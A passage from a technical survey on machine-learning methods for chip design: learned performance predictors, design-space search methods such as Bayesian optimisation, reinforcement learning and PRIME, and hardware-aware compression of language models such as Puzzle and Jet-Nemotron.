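The autotuner only needs the model to get a good candidate onto the shortlist, not to identify the best one. *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for measuring how well models do this. It has 13 million pairs of a kernel and a tile size, and 31 million pairs of a whole program and a memory layout, which is the order in which the chip stores each array's dimensions. The program graphs average more than 7,700 nodes, so a graph and the model's working data may not fit in one device's memory during training.

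The baseline model ranks layouts poorly. On one collection of varied programs, it ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly (a Kendall's tau of 0.21). Its first choice was on average 14.1% slower than the best layout, but the best of its top ten was only 0.6% slower. Ranking errors matter less on this collection because the layouts are close to the compiler's default and many run at similar speeds. With randomly chosen layouts, the best of the top ten was still 5.7% slower, and the model needed a shortlist of 100 out of 1,000 to get within 1.6%.

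Google uses a learned model in its production tile-size autotuner, which runs daily on the most heavily used kernels and saves about 2% of all TPU compute time. The model doesn't increase that saving, but it makes the search about 20 times faster, according to Phothilimthana and colleagues.

To compare chips, a designer needs the time each chip takes on each layer, not just a ranking of the chips on that layer. One chip may be faster on attention and another on the remaining layers, so the designer has to add up the times and may also have to check the total against a limit.

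### Learning what the formulas leave out

*TpuGraphs* ends by suggesting that formulas should handle what is easy to calculate and a learned model should correct them. Concorde does this for processors. For each component, such as the queue of pending memory reads, it calculates how fast the program could run if only that component limited it. These speeds are like the ceilings in a roofline, but there are many more of them. Using the lowest ceiling as the prediction gives an average error of 65%, partly because bottlenecks overlap. A small neural network reduces the average error to 2%, taking as input the distributions of these ceilings and data on stalls and delays. About one prediction in 40 is still off by more than 10%.

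These fast predictions require a lot of computation beforehand. Simulating the training examples took 16.8 hours on 512 processor cores, and analysing each new stretch of program takes as long as 7 to 107 simulations. After that, the model can evaluate any one of up to 10²³ processor designs in a fraction of a millisecond. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues made 143 million predictions in about an hour to find out which components slowed each program. They estimate that their simulator would have needed a month on a 1,024-core server for the same work.

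*PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for GPUs. It splits a kernel into tasks, simulates how the GPU distributes them among its cores, and calculates the minimum time each type of circuit would need. A small network then predicts what fraction of this ideal speed the kernel will reach. On the six GPU types in its training data, PipeWeave's average error across four common kernels was 6.8%, compared with 72% for the roofline model and 43% for NeuSight, an earlier learned model.

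The roofline's error on matrix products was 11% on Nvidia's H20 and 127% on the H800. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H800 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed, so software can easily keep the H20's arithmetic units busy. Programs on the H800 rarely get near the peak speed used in the roofline estimate.

A learned model can predict a program's total time accurately even when it predicts individual kernels poorly. In one test with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, NeuSight's predicted total was within 0.5% of the measured time because its overestimates for some kernels cancelled its underestimates for others. A search can't rely on these errors cancelling, since a new chip may speed up one type of kernel and not the rest.

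### Mixing cheap and costly estimates

Architects usually narrow the field with formulas and check a few designs with a detailed simulator. Multi-fidelity methods also use the simulator's results to correct the formulas' estimates. In *Polaris*, Sakhuja, Hong and Lin (2024) first trained a network on 65,536 Timeloop results for Gemmini, an open accelerator design. The network compresses a chip and its mapping into two numbers and predicts the energy-delay product from them. They kept the part that does the compression, attached a Gaussian process (a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction), and fitted the combined model to data from a set of 4,096 simulations of the chip's RTL. This model, Starlight, makes 6,500 predictions a second. Its reported accuracy of 99% is a rank correlation, and the energy figures still come from Timeloop because the RTL simulator measures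 only time.

Polaris, the search built around Starlight, uses Bayesian optimisation and simulates the RTL of every design it picks. Its designs had an energy-delay product 2.7 times lower than DOSA's. Some of this improvement came from a larger array, which DOSA's search could not choose. The improvement was smaller when Polaris could change only the mappings on DOSA's chips.

A more revealing comparison left RTL simulation out of the search. This version drew 480,000 random candidates per layer, used Starlight to pick the best, and simulated only that one. The resulting energy-delay product was about five times that of Polaris. Random sampling probably explains some of the gap, but a rank correlation of 0.99 over all designs is also weak evidence that the model correctly orders the few best ones, which matter most in a search. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem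 with Concorde, whose error rose from 2% on random designs to 3.25% on a real Arm core, probably because a well-balanced design has no single dominant bottleneck. Searching makes the problem worse because it favors designs that the model overrates. PRIME, a Google method, counters this by training its model to make pessimistic predictions for such designs.

Li and colleagues measured how often a fast, formula-based evaluator misses the best design. They simulated every design in ten wafer-scale design spaces for each of seven training workloads, 70 cases in all. The formulas' scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the simulator's, but the design they ranked first was the true best in only 5 cases. Given a quarter of the time needed to simulate every design, Polaris found the best one in 85% of its runs. Its average result was within half a percent of the best performance, but its worst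 run reached only 67% of it.

Their own method starts by running the formulas and the simulator on a random tenth of the designs and noting the largest disagreement. If that is 5%, a design that the formulas score 15% below the leader can't be the best, because errors of 5% in each direction would not close the gap. The method discards such designs and simulates the rest. It found the best design in all 1,400 runs, but it is guaranteed to do so only if the two don't disagree by more on any unsampled design.

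The saving is modest, since the method still simulated 20% of the designs on average and was about four times as fast as simulating them all. Li and colleagues also generated a space of 46,782 designs. If the method simulated 20% of those at 2.78 hours each, running the simulations one after another would take about three years. Simulation alone also determined which designs were best. A second simulator picked the same designs in four test cases, but nobody built the chips.

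### Unfamiliar chips and workloads

A learned model can lose much of its accuracy on hardware missing from its training data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast training jobs will run on different machines in a production fleet. Leaving one hardware type out of LEAP's training data lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of records at random lowered it by less than 2. The missing hardware's specifications lay within the range of the others, so specifications alone evidently weren't enough for accurate predictions. Leaving out one family of neural networks lowered accuracy by nearly 50 points.

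PipeWeave did much better, with an average error of 13% on five GPU types it had not seen. The error of Habitat, an older learned model, rose from 29% on familiar GPUs to 86% on these. But four of the five belong to generations in PipeWeave's training data, and one of them, the H100, has the same listed specifications as the H800, which was also in that data. The fifth, the RTX PRO 6000, came from a new generation. PipeWeave's errors on it were 9% and 11% in two tests of a complete language model, which is encouraging but not much evidence. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) still calls prediction from one GPU to another unsolved, because changes in caches and scheduling affect speed in ways the roofline does not capture.

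New data usually restores most of the accuracy that a model loses on programs or hardware it wasn't trained on. When Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues left one program at a time out of Concorde's training, the error on the omitted program stayed below 10% for 23 of 29 programs, but it was about 15% for three real workloads and higher for three artificial ones. They followed up on four programs, and training on a few thousand simulations of the new program removed most of the extra error. LEAP's operators first run real jobs on new hardware, and they retrain the model every night. *Aneto* (2026) needs only one measurement of a new workload to predict its speed on a processor with different memory.

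Someone designing a chip has no hardware to measure. *TADA* (2026) addresses part of this problem by describing each memory technology by its physical characteristics instead of its name, and training on many synthetic technologies, so that the model can accept one it wasn't trained on. Another approach is to have a language model write the formulas that predict a new design's performance, but *PerfReasoning* (2026) found that current language models often write unreliable ones, though they compare designs well. Calibration before tape-out therefore depends on detailed simulation, and engineers can't check the simulator against the chip until the first samples come back from the factory.

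## Choosing hardware parameters with few simulations

Before anyone writes RTL, architects have to choose the number and size of a chip's arrays, its scratchpad sizes, memory bandwidth and clock rate. If a detailed simulation takes hours, a team can test perhaps a few hundred combinations, so a search method should be judged by how good a chip it finds within that limit.

### One round of Bayesian optimisation

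Suppose a designer can choose 2, 4 or 8 arrays and a scratchpad of 8, 16 or 32 MB. That makes nine possible chips, and the designer has simulated three of them:

- 2 arrays and 8 MB: 20 ms
- 8 arrays and 8 MB: 13 ms
- 2 arrays and 32 MB: 18 ms

Bayesian optimisation usually fits a Gaussian process to such results. This model assumes that similar chips run at similar speeds. In the example, the correlation between two chips is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between them in doublings. The model starts from the average of 17 ms, with a standard deviation of 4 ms, and adjusts this for each untested chip by a weighted sum of the known results' distances from the average. For 8 arrays and 32 MB, the two tested chips that differ in one parameter each get a weight of 0.61, and the chip that differs in both gets −0.37:

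predicted time = 17 + 0.61 × (−4) + 0.61 × 1 − 0.37 × 3 = 14.1 ms

The model also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. A simple rule for choosing the next chip to simulate is to subtract two standard deviations from each candidate's prediction and pick the candidate with the lowest result.

| Untested chip | Predicted time (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Optimistic time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
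| 2 arrays, 16 MB | 19.2 | 0.7 | 17.8 |
| 4 arrays, 8 MB | 16.5 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| 4 arrays, 16 MB | 16.1 | 1.2 | 13.7 |
| 4 arrays, 32 MB | 15.9 | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| 8 arrays, 16 MB | 13.2 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 8 arrays, 32 MB | 14.1 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The search simulates the chip in the last row. Its predicted time is worse than the 13 ms already achieved, but the prediction is so uncertain that the chip could be much faster. Suppose the simulator returns 11 ms. The model then lowers its prediction for the chip with 8 arrays and 16 MB from 13.2 to 11.5 ms, with a standard deviation of 0.7 ms. That chip is now the only untested one whose optimistic time is below 11 ms, so the search simulates it next.

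### Evolution, reinforcement learning and tight budgets

Evolutionary search needs no statistical model. In the example, it might combine the number of arrays from the 13 ms chip with the scratchpad from the 18 ms chip, which gives the same candidate but no estimate of its speed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the parameters one after another, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat choices that led to fast chips.

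Kao, Jeong and Krishna (2020), in *ConfuciuX*, applied reinforcement learning to a chip that holds a whole network at once and gives each layer its own processing elements and buffers. Dividing 128 processing elements and 128 buffers among the 52 layers of MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, allows about 10⁷² combinations. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of its earlier choices. It goes through the layers in order:

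1. It receives ten numbers that describe the layer's shape, type and position, and the choices for the previous layer.
2. It picks one of 12 numbers of processing elements and one of 12 buffer sizes.
3. MAESTRO's formulas estimate the layer's latency or energy. The reward is the improvement over the worst layer result so far. If the chip exceeds its area or power budget, the attempt ends with a penalty as large as all the rewards collected up to that point.

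Once the policy converges, a genetic algorithm refines the policy's best design with small changes, such as raising the number of processing elements from 64 to 66 or swapping the resources of two layers.

The policy's advantage depended on the area budget. When the chip could use half of the maximum area, the policy and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached 21 million cycles after 5,000 attempts. With a tenth of the maximum area, the policy reached 32 million cycles, compared with 71 million for random search and 72 million for Bayesian optimisation, while the genetic algorithm found no design that fitted. With a twentieth, only the policy and a coarse grid search found designs that fitted, and the grid search's design was more than nine times slower.

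Recombination explains why the genetic algorithm struggled. If one parent uses most of its area for the early layers and the other for the late layers, a child can inherit both allocations and exceed the area budget. The policy's choice for each layer depends on its earlier choices, so it can learn to leave area for the later layers.

*Apollo* (Yazdanbakhsh, Angermueller and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with a Google simulator for small accelerators. The template has ten parameters and 453 million possible designs, but fewer than 1% of randomly chosen designs worked within an area of 6.8 mm². Each search method had 4,096 trials. Standard Bayesian optimisation, run on Google's Vizier service, proposed workable designs only 1.2% of the time, compared with 36% for evolutionary search. Another model-based method reached 80%, but only about a quarter of its trials were new designs,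 and its best chips were worse.

The strongest method, P3BO, runs several optimisers side by side, shares their results, and gives more trials to those that have done well. Its designs were 6.2% faster than Vizier's at 6.8 mm² and 24.6% faster at 4.8 mm², where even fewer designs work. It also found a slightly better chip than a search that engineers had narrowed by hand. The engineers had assumed a total memory of 4 to 16 MB, but P3BO's chip had 3 MB, which left more area for arithmetic.

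Apollo also tested whether results from one design task help with another. The group started the 4.8 mm² search with 100 designs from the 6.8 mm² search that would also fit the smaller area, excluding the highest-scoring ones. All the methods found good designs sooner. Vizier gained the most, improving from about 0.8 to 1.0 times the speed of a production accelerator. This is a modest form of transfer, because only the area limit changed, while the networks, chip template and simulator stayed the same.

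### Learning from a log of old simulations

A company that has designed several chips has a large log of old simulations. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) used such a log instead of running new simulations during the search. Their method, PRIME, trains a surrogate model on the log, searches for designs the surrogate predicts will be fast, and simulates only the 256 most promising ones at the end.

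An ordinary surrogate works badly for this, because an optimiser tends to pick designs that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be good. Suppose 10,000 designs all take 10 ms, and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 ms. The surrogate is quite accurate on average, but its lowest prediction will usually be close to 6 ms. The optimiser picks that design, which still takes 10 ms. The problem gets worse far from the training data, where errors are larger and there are more designs to choose from.

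Kumar and colleagues saw this with M4, an object-detection network used inside Google. The best of the 256 designs chosen with an ordinary surrogate took 1,140 ms, although the log already contained a design that took 780 ms.

PRIME deliberately makes the surrogate pessimistic about such designs. If f(x) is the predicted latency of design x and y is its simulated latency, training minimises:

loss = average of (f(x) − y)² over working designs in the log − α × average f(x) over designs that an optimiser picks − β × average f(x) over infeasible designs

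The first term fits the surrogate to the logged data. For the second, training repeatedly runs a short search for designs that the current surrogate predicts will be fast, and raises their predicted latency. The weight α controls the strength of this penalty. The third term raises the predicted latency of infeasible designs, which failed to compile or run, to steer the search away from them. Methods before PRIME often discarded these designs because they have no latency to learn from. On M4, the full method found a design that took 370 ms. The result was 433 ms without the infeasible designs and 478 ms without the designs found by the short search.

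The main results come from three settings. The first two columns of numbers show how many times lower latency was with PRIME's designs.

| Setting | Compared with the best design in the log | Compared with the best simulator-driven method | Reduction in simulation time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network at a time | 2.46 | 1.54 | 93% |
| Several networks together | 3.95 | 1.20 | 99% |
| Networks absent from the training data | – | 1.26 | – |

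Some of these figures overstate the method's advantage. The log contained only the worst working designs from a random sample, up to 8,000 of them, so its best design was a weak baseline. The time savings account for the time PRIME needs to run its surrogate, but not the time spent on the simulations that filled the log. They apply to a company that already has a suitable log, and each comes from a single test case.

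The factor of 1.54 depends mainly on two speech-recognition networks. On these, PRIME's chips took about 130 ms, while those from evolutionary search took 771 and 865 ms. On the other seven networks, PRIME's average advantage was only about 4%, and it did worse on two. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the simulator-driven methods got stuck early. The speech networks have around 20 MB of weights and need a lot of on-chip memory, which the chips designed by those methods evidently lacked.

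The designs meant to run all nine networks differ in the same way. PRIME's has half as many cores as the one from evolutionary search and twice as much memory per processing element. It takes up 47 mm² instead of 92 mm², and its average latency is 384 ms instead of 519 ms. But it is 40% slower on U-Net, an image-segmentation network that requires a lot of arithmetic.

Kumar and colleagues also compared PRIME with a human-designed chip, Google's Edge TPU. Chips that PRIME specialised for a single network used less area and had, on average, 2.69 times lower simulated latency. The speech networks raise this average too. On the three MobileNet classifiers, which the Edge TPU's designers had in mind, latency was 1.85 times lower. The Edge TPU also has to run many networks, not just one.

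### Building in what engineers know

PRIME learns from data, but an engineer could supply some of the same knowledge directly, such as the fact that a half-empty array wastes time. Sakhuja, Shi and Lin did this for Bayesian optimisation with Spotlight, a tool they describe in *Leveraging Domain Information for the Efficient Automated Design of Deep Learning Accelerators*.

A Gaussian process works poorly with parameters that have no natural order. For example, the loop that the chip runs in parallel is represented by one of seven labels, and knowing the speed under one label does little to predict the speed under another. Spotlight first converts the raw parameters into features that engineers associate with speed, such as the fraction of the array in use, the degree of parallelism, and the approximate number of transfers from memory. Many of these features have a roughly linear relation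 to speed, so a simple linear model can replace the usual model, which takes more computation. An outer search then tries 100 chips, and for each chip an inner search tries 100 mappings per layer.

For the image classifier ResNet-50, Spotlight's chip was 135 times as fast as one from ConfuciuX. Little of that speedup comes from the features. ConfuciuX can choose among only three styles of mapping and can't fit tile sizes to scratchpad sizes, which Sakhuja and colleagues consider the main source of Spotlight's gains. When they changed only the search method, the features improved results by up to a factor of two over ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but the ordinary version did better for a transformer.

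Of the chips that Spotlight tried, 82% were better than the best one random search found. It is not obvious why the search works this well, because its model did little better than chance in a separate test on unseen designs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.08, and the model identified about 24% of the best fifth of designs, compared with 20% for a random order.

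*DOSA*, the gradient-based method mentioned earlier, builds in more knowledge and needs no separate search over chips. It starts from the mappings and works out the smallest chip that can run them. If a layer's tile has 4,096 weights and 896 inputs of one byte each, the scratchpad needs about 5 KB. If the mapping runs 64 input channels and 64 output channels in parallel, the array must be 64 by 64. For a whole network, *DOSA* sets each parameter to the largest value that any layer needs.

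The search then treats the tile sizes as continuous numbers and calculates how the energy-delay product of the whole network changes with each of them. It adjusts all the layers together, with about 20 variables per layer, and every few hundred steps it rounds the tile sizes to values that divide the layer's dimensions evenly. Adjusting the layers together matters because they share one chip, and a larger scratchpad may help one layer but raises the energy of every access by the others.

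With similar numbers of evaluations, DOSA's designs had an energy-delay product 2.80 times lower than those from random search and 12.59 times lower than those from Bayesian optimisation. Random search beat Bayesian optimisation by a factor of about 4.5, the opposite of what Sakhuja and colleagues found, even though the Bayesian search used Spotlight's settings. This may be partly because the two methods divided their evaluations differently. Random search tried 10 chips with 1,000 mappings per layer, while Bayesian optimisation fitted its model to 100 chips with 100 mappings per layer.

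DOSA also improved on a hand-designed version of the open accelerator Gemmini by a factor of 1.82. Here the search chose the buffer sizes and mappings, and a small neural network corrected the latency formulas to match simulations of the chip's RTL. The energy figures still came from formulas. Gradients are less helpful for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to fuse two layers, and DOSA leaves fusion out.

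### Producing a design in one step

All these methods run a new search for each task. In *AIRCHITECT v2*, Seo, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) instead trained a transformer to predict hardware parameters directly from the task. Given the three dimensions of a matrix product and the dataflow, it outputs a number of processing elements and a buffer size.

The training data pair 100,000 layers with the designs that ConfuciuX found for them. In the first of two training stages, an encoder learns to place layers that need similar chips close together and to predict their latency. In the second, a decoder learns to predict the chip's parameters from a layer's position. It first picks a range for each parameter and then a value within that range, which combines the reliability of choosing from fixed options with the precision of predicting a continuous value. Seo and colleagues report that the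 model was 15% better than existing techniques at identifying the best designs, and that latency on unfamiliar networks improved by a factor of about 1.7.

The model chooses among only 64 × 12 = 768 possible chips, few enough to try them all with fast formulas, although there are more than a billion possible inputs. It learns from ConfuciuX's answers, which are not always optimal, and it chooses a chip for one layer at a time, whereas a real chip has to run every layer.

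*DiffAxE* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates chip configurations to match a performance target set by the user. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into a finished output in small steps. *DiffAxE* covers only single-core chips.

### Which algorithm is best?

The conflicting results for random search and Bayesian optimisation are hard to interpret because each group used its own chips, networks and settings. Krishnan and colleagues built ArchGym to test search algorithms under equal conditions. All its simulators share the same interface. The algorithm sends an action, which is a full set of parameter values. The simulator returns an observation, such as latency, power and area, and a reward that rises as the design approaches its target. Any algorithm that uses this interface can run on any of the simulators.

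The group tested random search, Bayesian optimisation, a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning and ant-colony optimisation, which makes the parameter values of good designs more likely to be chosen in later rounds. The four tasks were designing a memory controller, designing an accelerator similar to Eyeriss, designing a complete chip for augmented-reality devices, and mapping a network. The group tried many settings (hyperparameters) for each algorithm, such as the genetic algorithm's mutation rate. In total they ran 21,600 experiments and about 1.5 billion simulations.

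Every algorithm did well with some hyperparameters and badly with others. The middle half of an algorithm's results spanned up to 90% on the memory controller, 20% on the accelerator and 40% on the augmented-reality chip. But with the right hyperparameters, each algorithm matched the best result of the others. Krishnan and colleagues call this dependence on hyperparameters the "hyperparameter lottery". A researcher can make almost any new method look best by tuning it carefully and running the older ones with default settings.

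After about 4,000 tuning experiments over two days, a plain genetic algorithm found faster mappings for two image classifiers than GAMMA, the genetic mapper with specialised operators. The results of the comparisons in Apollo and ConfuciuX may also depend on tuning, because Apollo used default settings throughout and ConfuciuX's genetic baseline had a single mutation rate.

However, the algorithms tie partly because of how Krishnan and colleagues define an optimal design. They count any design that meets the user's targets, and several quite different designs can do that. In one test, all five algorithms found a memory controller that used 1 watt, but with different schedulers and buffer sizes. The gaps between algorithms might be larger if the goal were the fastest possible chip.

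Tuning also uses simulations, so a team that can run only a few hundred cannot use thousands to find good settings. With a limit of 10,000 simulations or fewer, random search performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation, the genetic algorithm and the ant-colony method, while reinforcement learning did poorly. With 100,000 simulations, reinforcement learning did much better, but the simpler methods remained competitive. When the simulator is slow, these results are a good reason to start with a simple method and to be sceptical of any new one that has not beaten random search with the same number of simulations.

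ArchGym saves every simulation, so even a failed search leaves data for training a surrogate. For the memory controller, a surrogate trained on data from several algorithms had up to 42 times less error than one trained on data from a single algorithm. Different algorithms explore different parts of the design space, so their combined data covers more of it.

More recent methods also use language models to propose designs. In tests on language-model inference, a method by He and colleagues matched or beat all its baselines in 74% of prefill settings and 87.5% of decode settings, with about half as many simulator calls as the competitive baselines. ArchGym's accelerator tests used older image classifiers, so its rankings may not hold for language-model inference. A test that also lets the network change takes even more computation if it has to train each new network to measure its accuracy.

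A shared test can show which algorithm gets the best score from a simulator, but that score may not hold in another simulator. To check this, Sakhuja and colleagues used both MAESTRO and Timeloop to rank 100 of Spotlight's samples for each layer. On average, only 35% of the 20 best and 20 worst samples were the same in both rankings, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They advise designers to re-evaluate the top 20 designs with another tool before choosing one. None of the gains reported for these search methods was measured on a manufactured chip that the search had designed.

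## Fitting the network and its number formats to a given chip

Most teams that deploy a neural network can't change the chip it runs on, but they can change the network, including the type and width of each layer, the number of layers, and the number of bits in each weight. Hardware-aware neural architecture search automates the choice of layers for a particular chip. It needs a search space (the candidate networks), a search method, and an objective that includes speed or energy use on the chip as well as accuracy.

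### Measured speed in the objective

*MnasNet* (2018), a Google project, searched for image classifiers that run fast on a phone. Its search space divides the network into blocks of identical layers. For each block, the search picks the convolution type, filter size, number of channels, number of layers and a few other features. With five blocks of three layers each, this allows about 10¹³ networks, compared with 10³⁹ if every layer could differ.

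The search method is reinforcement learning with a recurrent network, much as in ConfuciuX. The recurrent network proposes a classifier, a program trains the classifier for only five passes through the data, and a Pixel phone runs it to measure its latency. The reward combines the two results:

score = accuracy × (latency / target latency)^−0.07

The exponent comes from a rule of thumb that doubling a network's latency usually comes with a relative accuracy gain of about 5%. Doubling the latency multiplies the score by 2^−0.07, or 0.953, which cancels a 5% gain almost exactly.

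Suppose the target is 75 ms. MobileNetV2, designed by hand, has an accuracy of 72.0% and takes 75 ms, so it scores 72.0. NASNet-A, which came from an earlier automated search, has an accuracy of 74.0% but takes 183 ms:

74.0 × (183/75)^−0.07 = 74.0 × 0.939 = 69.5

The less accurate network gets the higher score. The best-known network from the new search reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 ms, for a score of 75.0. MobileNetV2 comes near that accuracy only when it is widened, which raises its latency to 143 ms. Some of the gain came from an extra component that MobileNetV2 lacked, but without it the search still found a network with 74.5% accuracy at 77 ms. The search tried about 8,000 networks and took four and a half days on 64 TPUs.

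### Why operation counts mislead

Earlier searches often counted operations instead of measuring time. NASNet-A needs 564 million multiply-adds per image, slightly fewer than the original MobileNet's 575 million, but it takes 183 ms on the phone, compared with 113 ms for MobileNet. An operation count leaves out memory traffic, idle arithmetic units and the overhead of starting many small operations. Operation counts are especially misleading for the depthwise convolutions described earlier.

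The number of weights is also a poor guide to a model's speed. In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with 3.61 billion weights each on an Nvidia RTX 5070, a consumer GPU. The narrower, deeper one had 35% higher latency. On an H100, they found two models with the same throughput although one had 2.2 times as many weights.

Measuring every candidate on a device is slow, so later methods measured individual operations instead. *ProxylessNAS* (2018) searches with one oversized network that contains every option for every layer. According to *Search Space Adaptation for Differentiable Neural Architecture Search in Image Classification* (2022), gates keep only one path in memory at a time, and the program looks up each operation's latency in a table of earlier measurements. If a layer has a 70% chance of using a 2 ms operation and a 30% chance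 of using a 5 ms one, its expected latency is 2.9 ms. This figure changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the search can lower it by following gradients. *Once-for-All* (2019) trains a single network whose smaller sub-networks share its weights, and a designer then extracts a suitable sub-network for each device.

### Puzzle: replacing the layers of a trained language model

Even a shortened training run for each candidate is infeasible for a large language model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens. In *Puzzle*, Nvidia researchers Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) therefore started from a trained model, the parent, and replaced some of its layers with more efficient ones in five steps.

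1. They list alternatives for each of the parent's 80 layers. Six options for attention include storing fewer keys and values in the cache or skipping attention altogether. Nine options for the feed-forward part, the pair of large matrix products that follows attention, include narrower versions. This allows 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, different models.
2. They train each alternative separately to reproduce the output of the part it would replace. Attention and feed-forward alternatives train independently, so this takes 880 small training jobs instead of thousands for all the pairs.
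3. They measure each alternative's running time and memory use on the target GPU, for prefill and decode and at several batch sizes.
4. They put each alternative into the otherwise unchanged parent and measure how far the model's predictions move.
5. An integer-programming solver picks one alternative per layer. The assembled model then trains on up to 45 billion tokens to imitate the parent, which is known as distillation.

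If d(i, j) is the damage from using alternative j in layer i, t(i, j) is its running time, and x(i, j) is 1 for the chosen alternatives and 0 for the rest, the solver's problem is:

minimise Σ d(i, j) · x(i, j), subject to Σ t(i, j) · x(i, j) ≤ time limit and exactly one choice per layer

A similar constraint limits memory. The solver needs only seconds, because the formula assumes that the damage from separate replacements simply adds up.

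The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of its parent's accuracy on average, but only 93% on a summarisation benchmark. On H100s, with both models using 8-bit numbers, it produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per GPU as its parent, depending on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The solver reduced capacity only before layer 16 and after layer 42.

A smaller model is a natural baseline, since a user who wants more speed could switch to one. Bercovich and colleagues made a version of Llama 3.1 8B with about the same estimated speed on a consumer GPU as Meta's own 3B model. It scored 74.0 on a combined accuracy measure, while the 3B model scored 70.4 and the 8B parent 76.4. The search therefore recovered 3.6 of the 6 points that a user would have lost by switching to the 3B model.

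### Puzzle's successors

Many newer models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward networks (experts) but run only a few for each token. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, applied Puzzle to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The search removed a quarter of the experts. It also restricted 8 of the 18 attention layers that covered the whole text to the most recent 8,192 tokens.

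The usual damage score was unreliable for replacements for attention. Most next words depend on nearby text, so the score barely changes when the model loses long-range memory. The group instead scored these replacements with a test of reasoning over long documents.

On eight H100s, the new model produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as its parent with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. But its answers were also longer, with 1.57 times as many tokens at medium reasoning effort, which would cancel almost all of the larger gain. The group reports that the new model completed up to 1.29 times as many requests.

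At high effort, the new model's average accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 58.2% for the parent. But only the new model had extra reinforcement learning after the search, so the cuts may still have reduced accuracy. On the long-document test, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 40.8%, even though the search had used that test to choose which layers to restrict.

The assumption that damage adds up across layers is also doubtful, since pruning one layer changes the inputs of the layers after it. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, dealt with this by pruning in three rounds, briefly distilling the model after each and recomputing the damage scores for the next. They cut a model from 120.7 billion weights to 75.3 billion. A server with eight B200 GPUs then delivered about twice the total throughput while still giving each user 100 tokens a second.

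AutoCompress drops the separate damage scores. Like ProxylessNAS, it gives every option a probability and adjusts the probabilities by following gradients. Its loss combines the distillation error with a penalty for missing the budget:

loss = distillation error + α × sum over budgets of [max(0, ρ − 1) + max(0, 0.98 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the predicted resource use divided by the budget, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the model uses between 98% and 100% of its budget. Running-time predictions come from a table of layer times measured in the serving software. Filling the table for an RTX 5080 took about 3.5 GPU-hours.

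Liang and colleagues also compared the search with a baseline that used the same parent network, resource measurements and final training, but required every layer to have the same shape. This comparison best isolates the value of the search. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Target | AutoCompress | Uniform layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5070, sharing its memory with a game | 26.7% | 20.1% |
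| RTX 5080, coding assistant with long texts | 68.9% | 66.6% |
| H100s, batched serving | 67.9% | 67.3% |

Varying the layers helped most under the tightest budget, but in that case AutoCompress could also delete whole layers, which the baseline could not do. Neither model for the RTX 5070 is very capable. For the data-centre GPU, a uniform model fitted to measured resource use was nearly as good as one with varied layers.

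The idea behind Once-for-All has also returned in *Star Elastic* (2026), where a single training run yields nested models with 12, 23 and 30 billion weights. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the original model scored 73.1%, the 23-billion version 69.8% and the 12-billion version 57.4%. Speed-ups on an H100 reached a factor of 2.4.

### Jet-Nemotron and the cost of attention

Puzzle mostly shrinks or removes existing parts. In *Jet-Nemotron*, another Nvidia group (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced most attention layers with linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, and froze its feed-forward weights, so the search only had to train the attention parts.

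They first trained a network with both kinds of attention in every layer, picking one at random at each step, and then searched for the layers where full attention mattered most. Two of the 28 layers kept full attention, and two more kept attention over a limited window. Next they compared existing types of linear attention and designed a new one. Finally, they tried different head sizes and numbers of heads while holding the cache size fixed. The versions ranged from 1.62 to 1.98 billion weights, but all ran at between 2,952 and 2,986 tokens a second, and some of the larger ones were noticeably better at mathematics.

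The finished model decodes 15.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, a newer Alibaba model, with texts of 4,000 tokens and 53.6 times as fast with 256,000. Gu and colleagues explain that the speed-up can't go much higher because Qwen3 stores 56 times as many groups of keys and values, with eight in each of 28 layers (224 in all) compared with the new model's two in each of two layers.

Much of that figure comes from using Qwen3 as the baseline. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the new model's parent, already has a smaller cache than Qwen3. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen3 generates 61 tokens a second, the parent 241 and the new model 2,885, so the new model is about 12 times as fast as its parent. For short prompts, the new model's prefill was only about 1.15 times as fast as Qwen3's.

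The new model also beat its parent on most accuracy tests, scoring 60.8% against 59.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But it had trained on 400 billion more tokens, with added mathematics and code, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new architecture. According to *DASH* (2026), the search stages alone used 200 billion tokens. Once the linear-attention replacements are ready, *DASH* chooses where to put each kind of attention in minutes on one GPU.

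### LFM2: searching before pretraining

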